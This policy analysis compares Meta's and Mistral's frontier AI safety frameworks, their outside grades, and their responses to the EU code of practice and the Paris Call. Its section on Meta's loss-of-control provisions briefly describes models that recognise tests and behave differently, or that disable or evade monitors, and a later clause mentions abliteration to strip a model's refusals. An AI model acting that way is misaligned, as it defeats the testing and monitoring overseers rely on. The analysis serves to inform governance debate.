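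The defence also gets weaker with time. In October 2026 Mistral called its new model one of the strongest in the world for cybersecurity, which is among the most common subjects of safety frameworks. Constantin reports that a few days earlier Mensch had described the American lead as "not extremely large" and predicted that Mistral's next generation of models would narrow it considerably. Both statements are partly sales talk, but Mistral can hardly make these claims to customers and investors and then argue the opposite about its safety commitments.

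On balance, the defence is arguable for February 2025 and weak for late 2026. Even for 2025, it explains why Mistral might have thought it was excused, but not why the company never said so, when one paragraph on its website would have been enough.

### Governments and the missed deadline

The deadline fell at the Paris summit. Britain and South Korea had focused their earlier summits on safety, but France called its own the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the new name as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards the adoption of AI. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reached much the same view on the summit's second day, and called the emphasis on competition and economic growth a significant change in AI policymaking. The summit's official statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada,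 opens with bridging digital divides and speeding up progress towards the UN's development goals.

The Paris summit was an awkward place to check whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments, and the Seoul text made no government responsible for checking. The British government kept the list of commitments up to date, but METR, a nonprofit with no authority over the companies, compiled the public list of which companies had kept them.

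French officials were in the best position to press Mistral, since the Seoul text asks companies to share with their home governments what they withhold from the public. They may have pressed it in private. Mistral does work with some governments, since it let unnamed "state authorities" test a version of its latest model with reduced moderation and stronger hacking abilities before it released the weights. But a French government promoting AI adoption had little reason to draw attention to a gap at the country's best-known AI company, and most governments in its place would have had just as little.

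### How much a published framework is worth

METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance, and its March 2025 comparison of 12 frameworks found gaps. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no thresholds based on capabilities. Eight of the 12 gave conditions for halting deployment and seven gave conditions for halting development, both of which the Seoul pledge covers.

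Only six frameworks had thresholds and both kinds of condition: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that measure, 30% of the signatories had published what they promised, rather than 60%. Cohere's framework shows the difference most clearly. It concentrates on risks to the company's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but much less severe than the catastrophes the Seoul summit was about.

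A framework can also have the right headings and still be poor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 that existed in December 2025 and found them so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

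The Seoul commitments very probably affected when Meta published its framework, although the dates alone can't establish a motive. At least four companies have frameworks or files that date from February 2025, the month of the deadline, which would be quite a coincidence if each had been working to its own timetable. No law forced them to publish that month, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models were still half a year away and California had not yet passed its law.

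Meta may have planned to write a safety framework even without the summit deadline, and used the summit as a convenient release date. Experts were already drafting the EU code that winter, and any large developer could see that regulators would soon ask for something like a safety framework.

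## What Meta's framework says and how outsiders grade both companies

In its framework, Meta lists catastrophes that it wants to prevent, works out how somebody might use a model to cause each one, and sets its thresholds according to how much the model would help. Many other frameworks set a threshold on a worrying ability, such as expert knowledge of virology, which a vaccine laboratory would also want in a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meta belongs to, calls thresholds like Meta's "outcome-based thresholds" in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), and explains that they are meant to allow for abilities with both good and bad uses.

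### The six catastrophes

AGORA's archived copy of Meta's framework is version 1.1, although the text still describes it as the first iteration. It covers six outcomes in two fields: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons.

| Outcome | What somebody would use the model to do |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber 1 | Break into a fully patched, well-defended corporate network, with the whole attack automated |
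| Cyber 2 | Find and exploit serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them |
| Cyber 3 | Run long scams that groom their victims, on a scale that causes widespread economic damage |
| Chemical and biological 1 | Give small groups with low or moderate skills known weapons of medium impact |
| Chemical and biological 2 | Give highly skilled groups biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones |
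| Chemical and biological 3 | Help highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities |

An outcome must meet four criteria to be on the list: Meta can trace and simulate a path to it, it would be devastating on a large scale, it is impossible today with existing tools, and its effects would be immediate or irreversible. The last two criteria exclude many outcomes. A slow loss of trust in elections would probably not qualify, because it happens gradually and people might reverse it. The list also leaves out nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over a model.

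### Three levels of risk

Meta assigns each frontier model to one of three levels.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Who has access | What Meta does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | It gives no significant help with any threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Releases it |
| High | It gives significant help with a scenario but cannot carry one out | A core research team | Withholds it and works to bring the risk down to moderate |
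| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned form of release | A small number of experts | Stops development |

As an example involving Cyber 2, the outcome about unknown software flaws, suppose Meta is training a model it expects to be very good at reading code. Staff first compare the planned model with existing models from Meta and other companies to roughly estimate its abilities. If they expect it to go well beyond the current frontier, they hold workshops to look for new dangers, with outside experts where relevant.

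At an early checkpoint, Meta tests whether the model has the ability the scenario depends on: reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real code repositories. If the model does badly, Meta continues training and monitoring it. If it does well, Meta tests the whole scenario. To meet the scenario, the model would have to find and exploit flaws that take a team of human experts a month or more, in popular software with the best available protections. It would also have to do this quickly, or for much less than the same service costs on the black market.

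A model that speeds up this work but can't complete the attack is at the high level. Meta keeps it inside the research team and adds safeguards. A model that can complete the attack, when nobody could have done so without it, is at the critical level unless safeguards can contain the risk. Meta then pauses development and checks whether an attacker would still face another obstacle to causing the catastrophe, such as software makers noticing and patching the flaws within hours. If so, Meta adds that obstacle to the framework as a new threat scenario and assesses the model again, and the model can drop to high. If not, development stays paused until Meta has identified adequate safeguards.

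The strongest measure in Meta's framework begins as a pause, during which Meta can rewrite the framework. There is a sensible reason for this, since a simulated attack may skip practical difficulties that a real attacker would face. But Meta would be deciding whether the rule was too strict while that rule kept one of its expensive models on hold.

### How much depends on "uniquely enable"

According to the framework's glossary, a model is critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that can find and exploit the same flaws. If one model disappeared, attackers could use the other, so neither is uniquely enabling or, by this definition, critical.

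This could easily happen. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so the first open model with the same abilities might still have counted as unique because criminals could have downloaded it, but a second would not have.

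The second model might not count as high-risk either, because that level covers only models that can't carry out any scenario. A model that can carry one out, but isn't the only one that can, fits neither definition. Meta would presumably treat it as high-risk. However, the framework's studies compare people who use the model with a control group that already has "existing AI models", so a model that only matches its rivals might appear to add nothing and be rated moderate.

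The word "uniquely" creates a loophole, but it also has a rationale. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of private machines, withholding a similar one protects very few people. For a similar reason, the EU code exempts developers from guarding the weights of models less capable than an open model. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies that measure risk against their competitors could lower standards together.

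The rest depends on Meta's judgement. Meta explains in footnotes that the science does not yet allow fixed numbers for how well a model must do on the dangerous abilities, or for how much help is "significant". Experts deliberate, senior managers approve the result, and an unnamed "leadership team" decides on release. For any model below the critical level, Meta also weighs the benefits. This was an honest description of the science in early 2025, but two careful people with the same test results could assign a model to different levels. Hardly anyone outside Meta could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, although the Seoul text says this should be possible.

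### Open release in the first framework

Meta did not set a stricter threshold for open weights. It said it intended to keep releasing models openly, and it presented openness partly as a safety measure because outsiders can test a model they can download. The form of release affects only the assessment, in which testers judge the risk of the release Meta has planned and should allow for extra tools an attacker might attach to the model. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish but acceptable inside Meta's own apps.

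Most of the safeguards it lists, such as misuse filters, sanctions checks, country blocks and safety training, do little once the weights are public. Staged release suits open-weight models best because it gives defenders time to prepare.

In the framework, Meta also promises to test whether safeguards on models "not being considered for external release" withstand attack, but oddly makes no such explicit promise for the models it does publish. The omission may just be careless drafting, and Meta corrected it in the next version.

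### What the revisions changed

Version 1.1 seems to have changed little. The Future of Life Institute dates it to July 2025, but Meta's change log has no entry between the "initial version" of 3 February 2025 and version 2.0 of 7 April 2026.

Meta thoroughly rewrote its framework in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The instruction at the critical risk level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change log lists both changes, but Meta's public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), mentions neither and calls the new version "more rigorous".

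The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among four companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Weakened" is the right word for Meta, because its new framework still allows development of a critical model to continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The old framework never promised a permanent stop either, since it let Meta continue once it had identified adequate safeguards. The new one is slightly stricter on this point because the safeguards must be in place and validated. METR (2025) defines a condition for halting deployment as a commitment to stop deploying if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready, and Meta's framework still meets that definition.

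But the default has changed. Under the old text, reaching the critical level triggered a pause and limited access to a handful of experts. Under the new one, Meta tightens access controls as far as is "commercially practicable", a qualification also in the old text, and continues if it is satisfied with the result. The new framework's main table sets a looser condition than the text that follows it, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", so an executive could cite the table to justify further training.

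Much of the rest is stronger. "Substantially contribute", meaning that the model is a material factor, replaces "uniquely enable" as the main test, so a model can now be high-risk even if its rivals are just as dangerous. "Uniquely enable" is still one of two routes to the critical level. Another criterion is that a catastrophe must be impossible with existing tools. Meta no longer counts general-purpose AI among those tools, so a danger doesn't drop off the list just because someone else's model has already created it. The attack on a corporate network now has to beat only typical defences, not state-of-the-art ones.

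The old glossary defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the most advanced ones. Read literally, this definition excluded models that only matched the best, although the introduction said "match or exceed". The new definition covers models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing ones, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25, would have fallen well short of that threshold.

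The new framework also sets numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate risk. If it solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't deploy it until harder tests are finished. The test is cautious because a model with only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single attempt would solve about 75% of them within ten (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

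Meta's example of an acceptable standard for biological risk is less reassuring. A model above the moderate level would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when the tester is trying to trick it. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half the questions in the second case. Meta says it may set higher thresholds for more capable models or riskier forms of release.

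For open-weight models, Meta now tests safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. Before release, it also trains the model in the dangerous fields to estimate the greatest capability anyone could get from it. This training is probably the most useful addition for a company that publishes weights, because it tests what people can do with a downloaded copy. Meta must update its published risk report if it later releases the weights of a model it had kept closed.

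### The addition of loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It looks for two failures that would have to come first, in the ability to test a model before release and in the ability to monitor it afterwards, instead of trying to list the disasters that might follow. Testing could fail because new abilities arrive faster than staff can evaluate them, or because a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Monitoring could fail because a model disables the monitor or learns to evade it.

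Meta first checks for simple warning signs, such as whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If it finds one, it runs harder tests. It also measures whether the model tends to misbehave, not only whether it could. Its example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. These limits are generous, and Meta says it may revise them.

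The planned safeguards are mostly research, including work on detecting suspicious behaviour better and keeping models easy to monitor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across all 12 companies, so a firmer list may not have been possible.

In October 2026 the framework had a third name, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company evaluated its new open model under this framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't compare these thresholds with April's, so it doesn't show whether Meta restored, kept or further softened its pledge to pause.

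### Did state law cause the revisions?

Two American states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, which could explain Meta's revisions without reference to the Seoul commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same two thresholds after amendment and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

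Neither law can explain the first framework, because California's governor did not sign SB 53 until September 2025, seven months after Meta published it. But the April 2026 version closely matches SB 53. Meta's new compute threshold uses the law's number and unit, "integer or floating point operations". The law requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, protect whistleblowers, review their frameworks every year and justify material changes, and Meta's revised framework has provisions on all of these. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades its developer's control, which the first framework had left out. The EU probably influenced the revision too, since its code also lists loss of control and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine companies four months later.

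State law therefore seems to explain most of what Meta added in 2026 better than the Seoul commitments do, although whether SB 53 strictly applied to Meta depends on how much computation went into its largest models. The law does not require a company to delete the word "stop", but it may have given Meta a reason to. A large developer now faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a company is less likely to violate a vaguer promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. But a fine of that size would matter little to Meta, and competition may be a simpler explanation for the deletion, since three of its rivals also loosened their pledges.

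Mistral is probably outside both laws for now. Its revenue for 2025 was almost certainly below $500 million, though its Paris headquarters would not in itself exempt it. If its sales pass that figure in 2026, it would also have to reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens of training to do so. Unless Mistral has trained something much larger than its public models suggest, no American state requires it to publish a framework.

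### Scoring the 12 frameworks

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, so they scored Meta's earlier framework. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups, which cover identifying, analysing and treating risks and governing the process. They scored all 12 companies on every criterion and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons that readers can check.

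Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with Meta in between. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Meta also scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, since only Anthropic described such a post in detail and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned anything similar. Meta's 2026 framework partly fixes this by making the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for assigning risk levels and approving releases. However, neither is independent of the people building the models, because the director reports to the Chief AI Officer.

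The researchers scored only commitments they found in documents, so a company that writes a promise and ignores it scores better than one that takes the same precaution without writing it down. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Low scores are partly due to comparing a field a few years old with industries that learned from decades of accidents. But inexperience explains only part of the shortfall, since a company could reach 54% by copying its rivals' best practice.

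Mistral has no score, because it had no framework to assess.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers what both companies do as well as what they write. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, test results and the company questionnaire. Seven experts in AI and its governance, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The index uses the US grading scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

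| Area | Meta | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D- |
| **Overall** | **D+ (1.32)** | **F (0.33)** |

Meta came fourth of the nine companies, up from sixth in the previous edition, but its score was half that of Anthropic, which came first with only a C+ (2.66). Safety frameworks were Meta's best area. The institute credited the 2026 framework with more detail on how Meta identifies risks, but wanted measurable thresholds and outside audits. It also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting whistleblowers.

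Mistral came last. Two other companies failed, but xAI's 0.65 was close to a pass and Mistral's 0.33 was not.

There are reasons to doubt how much the index measures safety. The institute campaigns on AI safety, and two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether its leaders endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Mistral lost marks on the questionnaire indicator because it did not deal with the institute. But both indicators belong to information sharing, the only area where Mistral did not get an F, so they can't explain why it came last.

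More seriously, the reviewers could grade only what they could see. An F for governance may mean that Mistral has poor governance or that it keeps its arrangements private. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The grade for current harms draws partly on safety tests that outsiders run on the models, so secrecy does not fully explain the grades. The institute told Mistral to improve its weak results on those tests. Open weights do not fully explain the grades either, since Alibaba and Z.ai also publish their weights and got a C- for current harms.

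The safety framework grades for Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral may also be inconsistent. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a D- without a published framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Mistral got an F, although it is subject to the AI Act and has signed the EU code. The reviewers may have discounted European rules that nobody could enforce until August 2026, but the gap between a D- and an F is not a precise measurement.

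The index also overlaps with the SaferAI study because the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks are the same headings that the SaferAI researchers used: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment and risk governance. The two sources' agreement that Meta's framework is detailed in places and vague about thresholds is therefore not fully independent.

The institute lists Meta's Seoul commitments as "substantially implemented", based on Meta's own answer to the questionnaire. Mistral gave no answer that could have qualified it for the same status.

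## Why Meta refused the EU code and Mistral signed it

Joel Kaplan, who replaced Nick Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs in January 2025, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July, eight days after the Commission published the EU code. *AI Act* (2026), a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, reproduces his post. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote. He complained that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he didn't name any. He also cited a letter from more than 40 large European businesses asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act.

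Mistral had also asked for that delay to the law, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. But by the day of Kaplan's post, Mistral had said it would sign the code that Meta was refusing, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

### Meta's case against the Act

Kaplan opposed the code long before it was finished. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, he called it "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). Meta had published its own safety framework the day before. The company was evidently willing to write a safety framework, but not to accept the draft rules for submitting one to a regulator.

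Meta made its fuller argument in papers for governments. Several of these papers are in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), Germany's public record of lobbying. In a paper sent to the German digital ministry on 19 May 2025, Meta asked the EU to pause the Act for at least two years. It called the code's problems "emblematic" of the Act's and wrote that fixing the draft code would not resolve those in the Act. Meta took this position almost two months before the final code came out, so even a much better draft would not have answered its main complaint.

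Meta set out that complaint at length on 14 October 2025, in a submission to the Commission that also covered privacy law and the rules on batteries in AI wearables. It asked the Commission to delete the Act's whole chapter on general-purpose models and to regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. Meta also fairly criticised how the EU made the law, pointing out that legislators had added the chapter after the Commission finished its impact assessment and that nobody had estimated what the new rules would cost.

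Regulating how models are used works well when the user is a bank or an employer that an inspector can visit, but a regulator may never find someone who downloads a model to write malware. Meta accepted this in practice, since its framework at the time required it to withhold any model that reached the high-risk level, whatever its customers planned to do with it.

Meta also objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations. It argued that computing power is a poor measure of danger because efficient models such as China's DeepSeek R1 reason about as well as much more expensive ones. It added that developers can't count their operations exactly, and the Commission's own guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. The first argument is good, but the second matters only to companies near the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly four times the threshold, would still be well above it after a 30%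 correction.

Meta also argued that the science wasn't ready. The Act calls for evaluation with "standardised protocols", but the field has not agreed on any, and Meta predicted that companies would produce paperwork without making anyone safer, which it called "safety theater". This argument has some merit, but Meta put numerical thresholds in its own framework six months later, despite the lack of agreed tests. Meta also wrote in 2025 that the systemic risks behind the rules had "not materialised", a claim that became harder to defend after Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws the following spring.

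### Does the code go "far beyond" the Act?

Kaplan did not specify which measures he objected to, but earlier complaints suggest what he had in mind. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German register, criticized the second draft's rules on outside assessment and copyright. Meta's October submission objected to open-ended monitoring after release.

| Measure | The Act | The final code |
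| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluation | Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing". | Independent evaluators must test a systemic-risk model, unless it is similarly safe to an accepted one or the company searched and found nobody qualified. |
| Copyright in what a model produces | Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. | Companies add technical safeguards against infringing outputs, prohibit infringing uses and handle complaints. |
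| Monitoring after release | Article 55 covers risks from a model's use and requires companies to track serious incidents. | Companies gather evidence about the model in use and give outside evaluators free access to it, with exceptions. |

Outside evaluation is the best example for Kaplan's claim that the code goes beyond the Act. The Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, and the code mostly removes that choice. The drafters could answer that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that good practice now includes outside testers, but a company that read only the Act would not expect to have to hire them.

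He also has a case on copyright. A policy to comply with copyright law most naturally concerns how a company collects its training data, and much of the code's copyright chapter covers this. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*, the code bars companies from getting around technical restrictions on scraping and from collecting material from piracy sites. It goes further by also requiring safeguards on what the model later produces. However, Meta's most developed copyright argument, made in October, was against Recital 106 of the Act, which refusing the code does not change. Under that recital, companies should respect EU copyright rules even when they train a model elsewhere.

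Kaplan's claim that the code goes beyond the AI Act is wrong about monitoring after release. Article 55 of the Act already covers risks from a model's use, and in October Meta itself said the open-ended monitoring duty came from the Act.

Monitoring is still the hardest of these duties for a developer of open weights, because the developer can't see what people do with copies on private machines. It can watch public forums and code repositories and invite reports from users. The EU code accepts these methods, but they will miss any use that is neither public nor reported. Copyright safeguards are also hard to maintain, because users can remove them. The code makes some allowance for this by letting developers of open-source models warn against infringing uses in the documentation instead of banning them by contract. Once a model is released, outside evaluation is easier for an open-weight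 developer than for a closed one, because publishing the weights counts as giving evaluators access.

The official reply to Kaplan's charge is that the code helps providers meet their existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*). That is hard to accept, at least on outside evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defended the code on other grounds, saying that AI companies and others had helped to design it and that it was "aligned with their needs" (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

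Andrews reports that some members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing risk. They also complained that most model providers had reportedly seen the full final draft when the Parliament had not. One of these members, Brando Benifei, said providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. He and Michael McNamara, another critic, still endorsed it as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025).

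"Far beyond" is therefore an exaggeration, though the code asks for some things that the Act leaves open. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission treats the code as the benchmark for showing compliance, MLex notes, so a measure in the code may shape what officials expect even of a company that refused it.

### The complaint about legal uncertainty

Kaplan's other reason, legal uncertainty, was better founded than the Commission's promise of "more legal certainty" suggests. The day after the code appeared, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warned its clients that signing was not a "safe harbour" and that the Commission still had to finish its guidelines on key definitions and its template for describing training data. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, the day Meta refused to sign. Signatories also agree to read the safety chapter in light of its purpose, which gives a regulator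 room to ask for more than the text literally requires.

The German trade body eco, whose members include Meta, complained that the third draft used the term "fully open source model" without defining it. Eco also asked whether a model still qualified if a contract ruled out some uses. The question mattered to Meta because its Llama licences prohibited certain uses.

But refusing to sign doesn't make the Act any clearer. Meta complained in October that the Act demands "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it, and the code does go into detail. A company that rejects the code has to work out those details itself, and it can expect more inspections than signatories, according to Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Meta gained the freedom to dispute the Act's meaning later without having already agreed to someone else's reading.

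### How Mistral could sign and still want a delay

Mistral opposed the Act's rules on models before the code existed. In November 2023, while negotiators were still debating whether the Act should cover models at all, Arthur Mensch argued publicly that it should regulate products and not the underlying models. That same month, France, Germany and Italy pushed unsuccessfully for self-regulation through codes of conduct. Two years later, Meta asked for something close to what Mensch had proposed.

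On 4 July 2025 Politico reported that 46 leaders of European companies wanted a two-year pause. In their letter, they complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*). The Commission declined, and within two weeks Mistral said it would sign the code. Mistral had confirmed its commitment by 31 July, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

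Mistral does not appear to have published its reasons for signing. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* mentions that Mistral had concerns about the legislation, but the statement it then quotes is OpenAI's. There is also no clear public record of what Mistral asked for while the experts were drafting the code.

Asking for a delay was consistent with signing the code, because the letter was about when the law should apply and the code is about how to comply once it does. A company can oppose a law and still sign the code if that is the easiest way to show regulators that it complies. Signing also gave up little, since signatories would have benefited along with everyone else if the EU had later postponed the duties.

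The order of events fits this account, because Mistral first asked for a delay and then promised to sign after the Commission refused. But Meta also asked for a pause, didn't get one, and still didn't sign, so losing the argument over timing can't fully explain Mistral's choice.

### The partial signature that Meta turned down

Meta could have signed only part of the code. By the time Kaplan announced the company's refusal, the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex. Two weeks after the refusal, xAI signed only the safety chapter. It complained publicly, in language much like Kaplan's, that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were overreach. According to the Commission, xAI must now show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

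Meta signed none of the code's three chapters, which suggests that it objected to all of them or to the whole exercise. If copyright had been its only serious problem, it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It had already started on some of what that chapter requires by publishing a framework. If the safety chapter was the obstacle, Meta could have signed the other two. Its October submission supports both readings, because it criticises the Act's rules on documentation, copyright and systemic risk and then asks the EU to repeal them all.

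A more innocent explanation may be that signing only part of the code brings only part of the benefit, and a company that expects to argue with the AI Office about one chapter may not think the other two are worth signing.

### What each company stood to gain

Meta estimated in October that the rules on general-purpose models would cost a company millions of euros per release and occupy tens of full-time technical staff. Meta can afford that far more easily than Mistral, yet Mistral signed. The code's lighter reporting for smaller companies may have helped. The safety chapter may also not have applied to Mistral yet, if the company had no systemic-risk model. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, uses all of its 123 billion parameters on every token, so it would have passed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations after about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more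 tokens than that, but Mistral hasn't disclosed how many it used.

Mistral sells to European businesses and works with public authorities, and it can easily show cautious buyers its signature on the Commission's list. In 2025 Meta gave its models away and made its money from advertising, so it had fewer such buyers to reassure. This is probably the best commercial explanation for why Mistral signed and Meta refused, although neither company seems to have offered it.

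Donald Trump had called for the EU to pause the AI Act, ITPro notes, so Meta could refuse to sign the code knowing that Washington was sympathetic. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American, and they signed. Signing was an easy way for Mistral to look like a good European company, but there is no evidence that the French government pressed it to sign.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. The fine might have made Meta reluctant to give the Commission more documents than it had to, although Google signed the code despite having received far larger fines from the Commission over the years.

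Meta's reliance on open weights distinguishes it from Google and OpenAI better than the other incentives do, because in mid-2025 its most important models were the ones it gave away. But Mistral also releases open models, and it signed. The European Commission lists other developers of open models as signatories too, such as Black Forest Labs and Pleias, though most of them are probably too small for the safety chapter to apply. Kaplan complained about the effect on open-source models in February but didn't mention them in July. Meta still didn't sign in 2026, when its flagship model, Muse Spark, was closed for months before an open version followed.

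### Meta's position since July 2025

Meta has kept asking for changes to the code it won't sign. In September 2025 it sent the German economics ministry a paper asking for revisions to the code, the guidelines and the template for training data. The Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026) still listed those revisions as an aim in June 2026. In February and March 2026 Meta sent the digital ministry two more papers as part of its campaign for a pause. The register's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), dated 31 August 2026, still lists the pause among Meta's aims. By then the Digital Omnibus had become law without the pause Meta wanted, and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

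Meta did agree in July 2026 to sign another EU code, on marking AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), the company's head of public policy in Europe, explains that Meta had been working on labels since February 2024 and that the code matched that work. Reinisch still warns against "additional regulatory complexity". A company will sign more readily when a code requires what it already does. But Meta also had a safety framework in July 2025, when it refused the general-purpose AI code, so this can only be part of the answer.

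### The Paris Call

The two companies diverged again on 9 November 2026, when Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered governments and AI companies and some of them signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced models. Mistral signed and Meta did not, according to both Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The first gives a total of ten companies and six countries, and the second lists nine of each. Google and the United States also did not sign, so Meta's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to the EU in particular.

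The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the website of the Élysée, the French presidency, credits the Seoul commitments with helping to prepare for cooperation. Mistral still had no public framework of its own when it endorsed the call.

The declaration contains few requirements that Mistral could fail to meet. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "as appropriate", a phrase that also weakened much of the Seoul text. They promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded. The declaration sets no deadline for publishing anything.

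One clause does bear directly on Mistral's business. In it, developers acknowledge the risk that people will strip out a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests), and the importance of dealing with that risk while keeping the benefits of open weights. The clause commits Mistral to recognising the problem but does not specify what the company will do about it.

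### Stated reasons and motives

Meta's conduct fits opposition to the Act itself better than its stated objection that the code went beyond the Act. If that objection had been its only reason for refusing, Meta should have been willing to sign a narrower code, or at least the chapters it could accept. Its May 2025 paper and its rejection of a partial signature both suggest it was not. Meta told German ministries much the same thing as it told the public, and it kept asking for a pause for more than a year after the refusal.

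That consistency shows what Meta wanted, but not why. Meta could have written those papers because it sincerely believed the rules would damage European AI, or because it expected the rules to be expensive and found Europe's competitiveness a more attractive argument than its own costs. Most companies probably have some of both motives, and Meta's executives may not be able to say which mattered more.

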